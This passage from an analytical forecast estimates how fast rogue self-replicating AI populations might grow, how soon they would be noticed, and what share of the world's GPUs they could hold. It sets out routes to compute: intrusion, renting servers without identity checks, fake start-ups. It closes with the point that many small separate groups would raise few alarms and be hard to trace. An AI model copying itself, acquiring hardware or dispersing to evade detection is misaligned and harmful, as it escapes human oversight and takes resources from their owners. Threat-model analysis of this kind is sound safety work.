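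The November figure was almost certainly too high, because nobody had publicly confirmed such a population by late that month. Responders could have mistaken some alarms for ordinary crime, but probably not a thousand of them. Ånestrand did not expect the population to stay secret either, since governments in the scenario are already hunting rogue AIs within the first few months.

The forecast of what models could do has proved more accurate than the population count. By 2026, open-weight models could copy themselves onto vulnerable machines in Palisade's tests, although the researchers supplied the targets. A later start is also possible. If the same growth had begun from one instance on 1 November, there would have been only about 17 instances by 1 December, and probably no alarm yet.

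Growth in the timeline slows considerably after November. The population goes from 100,000 to a million by April 2027, which is 3.3 doublings of about 45 days each. It then grows only 70 per cent by the middle of the year. Such a slowdown would be expected in a population that is losing instances to shutdowns and running short of hardware, and Ånestrand describes both.

The rogue AIs also switch to a larger model in 2027, so each instance needs more chips. AI 2027's compute forecast implies a world total of about 62 million H100-equivalents by mid-2027. Running 1.7 million instances would use 5.5 per cent of that at two chips each, or 22 per cent at eight. In the LessWrong discussion of the *AI 2027* offshoot, a reply that appears to be Ånestrand's says the model is too large for the population to exceed "a few million instances at most".

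Forecasts of when people will see a rogue population also have to allow for the time it takes to recognise one. A commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* gave a 20 per cent chance that AI-driven worms would appear by the end of 2026, and an 80 per cent chance that they would be spreading outside laboratories by the end of 2027. With weekly doubling, recognition typically comes 52 days after onset, so a worm would have to start by about 9 November 2026 to be recognised before the new year. Finding none by the end of the year would be weak evidence that none had started after that date.

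The commenter first thought that Guan and colleagues' worm copied only its controlling software. After another user pointed out that the worm could also install the model, the commenter agreed that the remaining gaps were probably easy to close. The commenter gave the 20 and 80 per cent figures before that correction, so they may be lower than the ones the commenter would have given afterwards.

### Could rogue AIs hold a noticeable share of all GPUs?

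LessWrong users have argued since 2024 about how much computing power rogue AIs could acquire and keep. One sceptic forecasts that they will never control more than 1 per cent of the computing used to run AI models. If half the world's capacity goes to running models, that limit is 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 100,000 reference instances. Ånestrand's scenario has a rogue population of exactly that size in November 2026, so it differs from the sceptic's forecast mainly in what could happen afterwards.

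The sceptics argue that AI chips are too valuable for their owners to neglect. Someone who can rent out a server full of H100s has a strong reason to notice when it stops earning money, and could wipe and restart it. Companies can also use the best models for defence, while rogue AIs would probably have weaker ones. As the population grows, more instances could attract attention, and large payments for computing would alert the police as well as cloud providers.

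Their opponents doubt that defenders will use these advantages. One commenter who works in computer security estimates that at least two out of three companies could not withstand a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. Such companies often leave known problems unfixed, so better AI tools might not help them. The commenter admits that the estimate may be biased, because customers tend to call after an attack. The estimate also covers manufacturers, hospitals and public services, most of which have few AI chips, so it is better evidence that rogue agents could break in than that they could find chips to run on.

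Rogue AIs might rent computing instead of breaking in. One participant reported renting three servers with eight H100s each without an identity check, enough for 12 reference instances, the number a single instance would reach after 3.6 doublings. Others suggest that rogue AIs could pay people to buy chips or set up fake start-ups. The sceptics reply that governments would find it easier to restrict payments for computing than to prevent all the crimes that might fund them. This is plausible for large purchases, but purchases of a few dozen chips at a time would be difficult to police in every country.

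AIs that rent computing also face competition. Legitimate companies can run similar agents, often more cheaply, and could push the price of that work down until rogue instances had no money left for new copies. Some participants point out that stealing computing avoids this limit, but the population then has to keep finding unprotected machines.

Another participant suggests that a good enough hacker could take over more than 90 per cent of the internet. Even if that were possible, most of those machines would not have AI chips. Unless the agents broke into at least one of the five largest chip owners, they would be limited to the 29 per cent of capacity that Epoch AI attributes to everyone else.

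The share of the world's AI computing capacity accessible to rogue agents could shrink further. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of that capacity and grow a third faster than the total each year, so their share reaches about 80 per cent within five years. If they kept intruders out, a rogue population with 1 per cent of world capacity would then occupy 5 per cent of the rest. A successful break-in at either company would make far more chips available.

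A population running a larger model would also reach a given share of world capacity in fewer doublings, because each instance uses more chips. One participant calculated that a very large model might run on 20 servers with eight H100s each. At 160 chips per instance, 2,500 instances would use 1 per cent of world capacity. Growing to that number from one instance takes 11.3 doublings instead of 17.6.

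A population could do a great deal of work with a small share of the world's computing capacity. METR's analysis of rogue replication, as summarised by the Longterm Wiki, considers populations that might grow large enough to do the work of millions of people. If each agent did the work of one person and 30 agents shared each reference instance, a million agents would use 0.17 per cent of world capacity. If each agent needed its own reference instance, they would use 5 per cent.

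Much of the disagreement is about whether rogue AIs could survive, which is easier than holding a noticeable share of GPUs. One participant who thinks they would be hard to eliminate imagines dozens or hundreds of separate groups with independent security, but explicitly does not claim that they could acquire 5 per cent of all GPUs. This participant expects chips to become harder for them to get over time.

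The sceptics have the stronger argument about share of world capacity. At 1 per cent of that capacity, 200,000 instances would cause about 200 alarms a day under the central assumption. If each instance lasted 90 days on average, the population would also have to replace more than 2,200 a day to stay the same size. It might manage that for a while if defenders were slow or disorganised, but it would be very unlikely to go unnoticed.

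Small, separate groups would be much harder to eliminate. Three hundred groups of ten reference instances would use 6,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.015 per cent of world capacity. Together they would cause only about three alarms a day, and finding one group would not necessarily lead investigators to the others.
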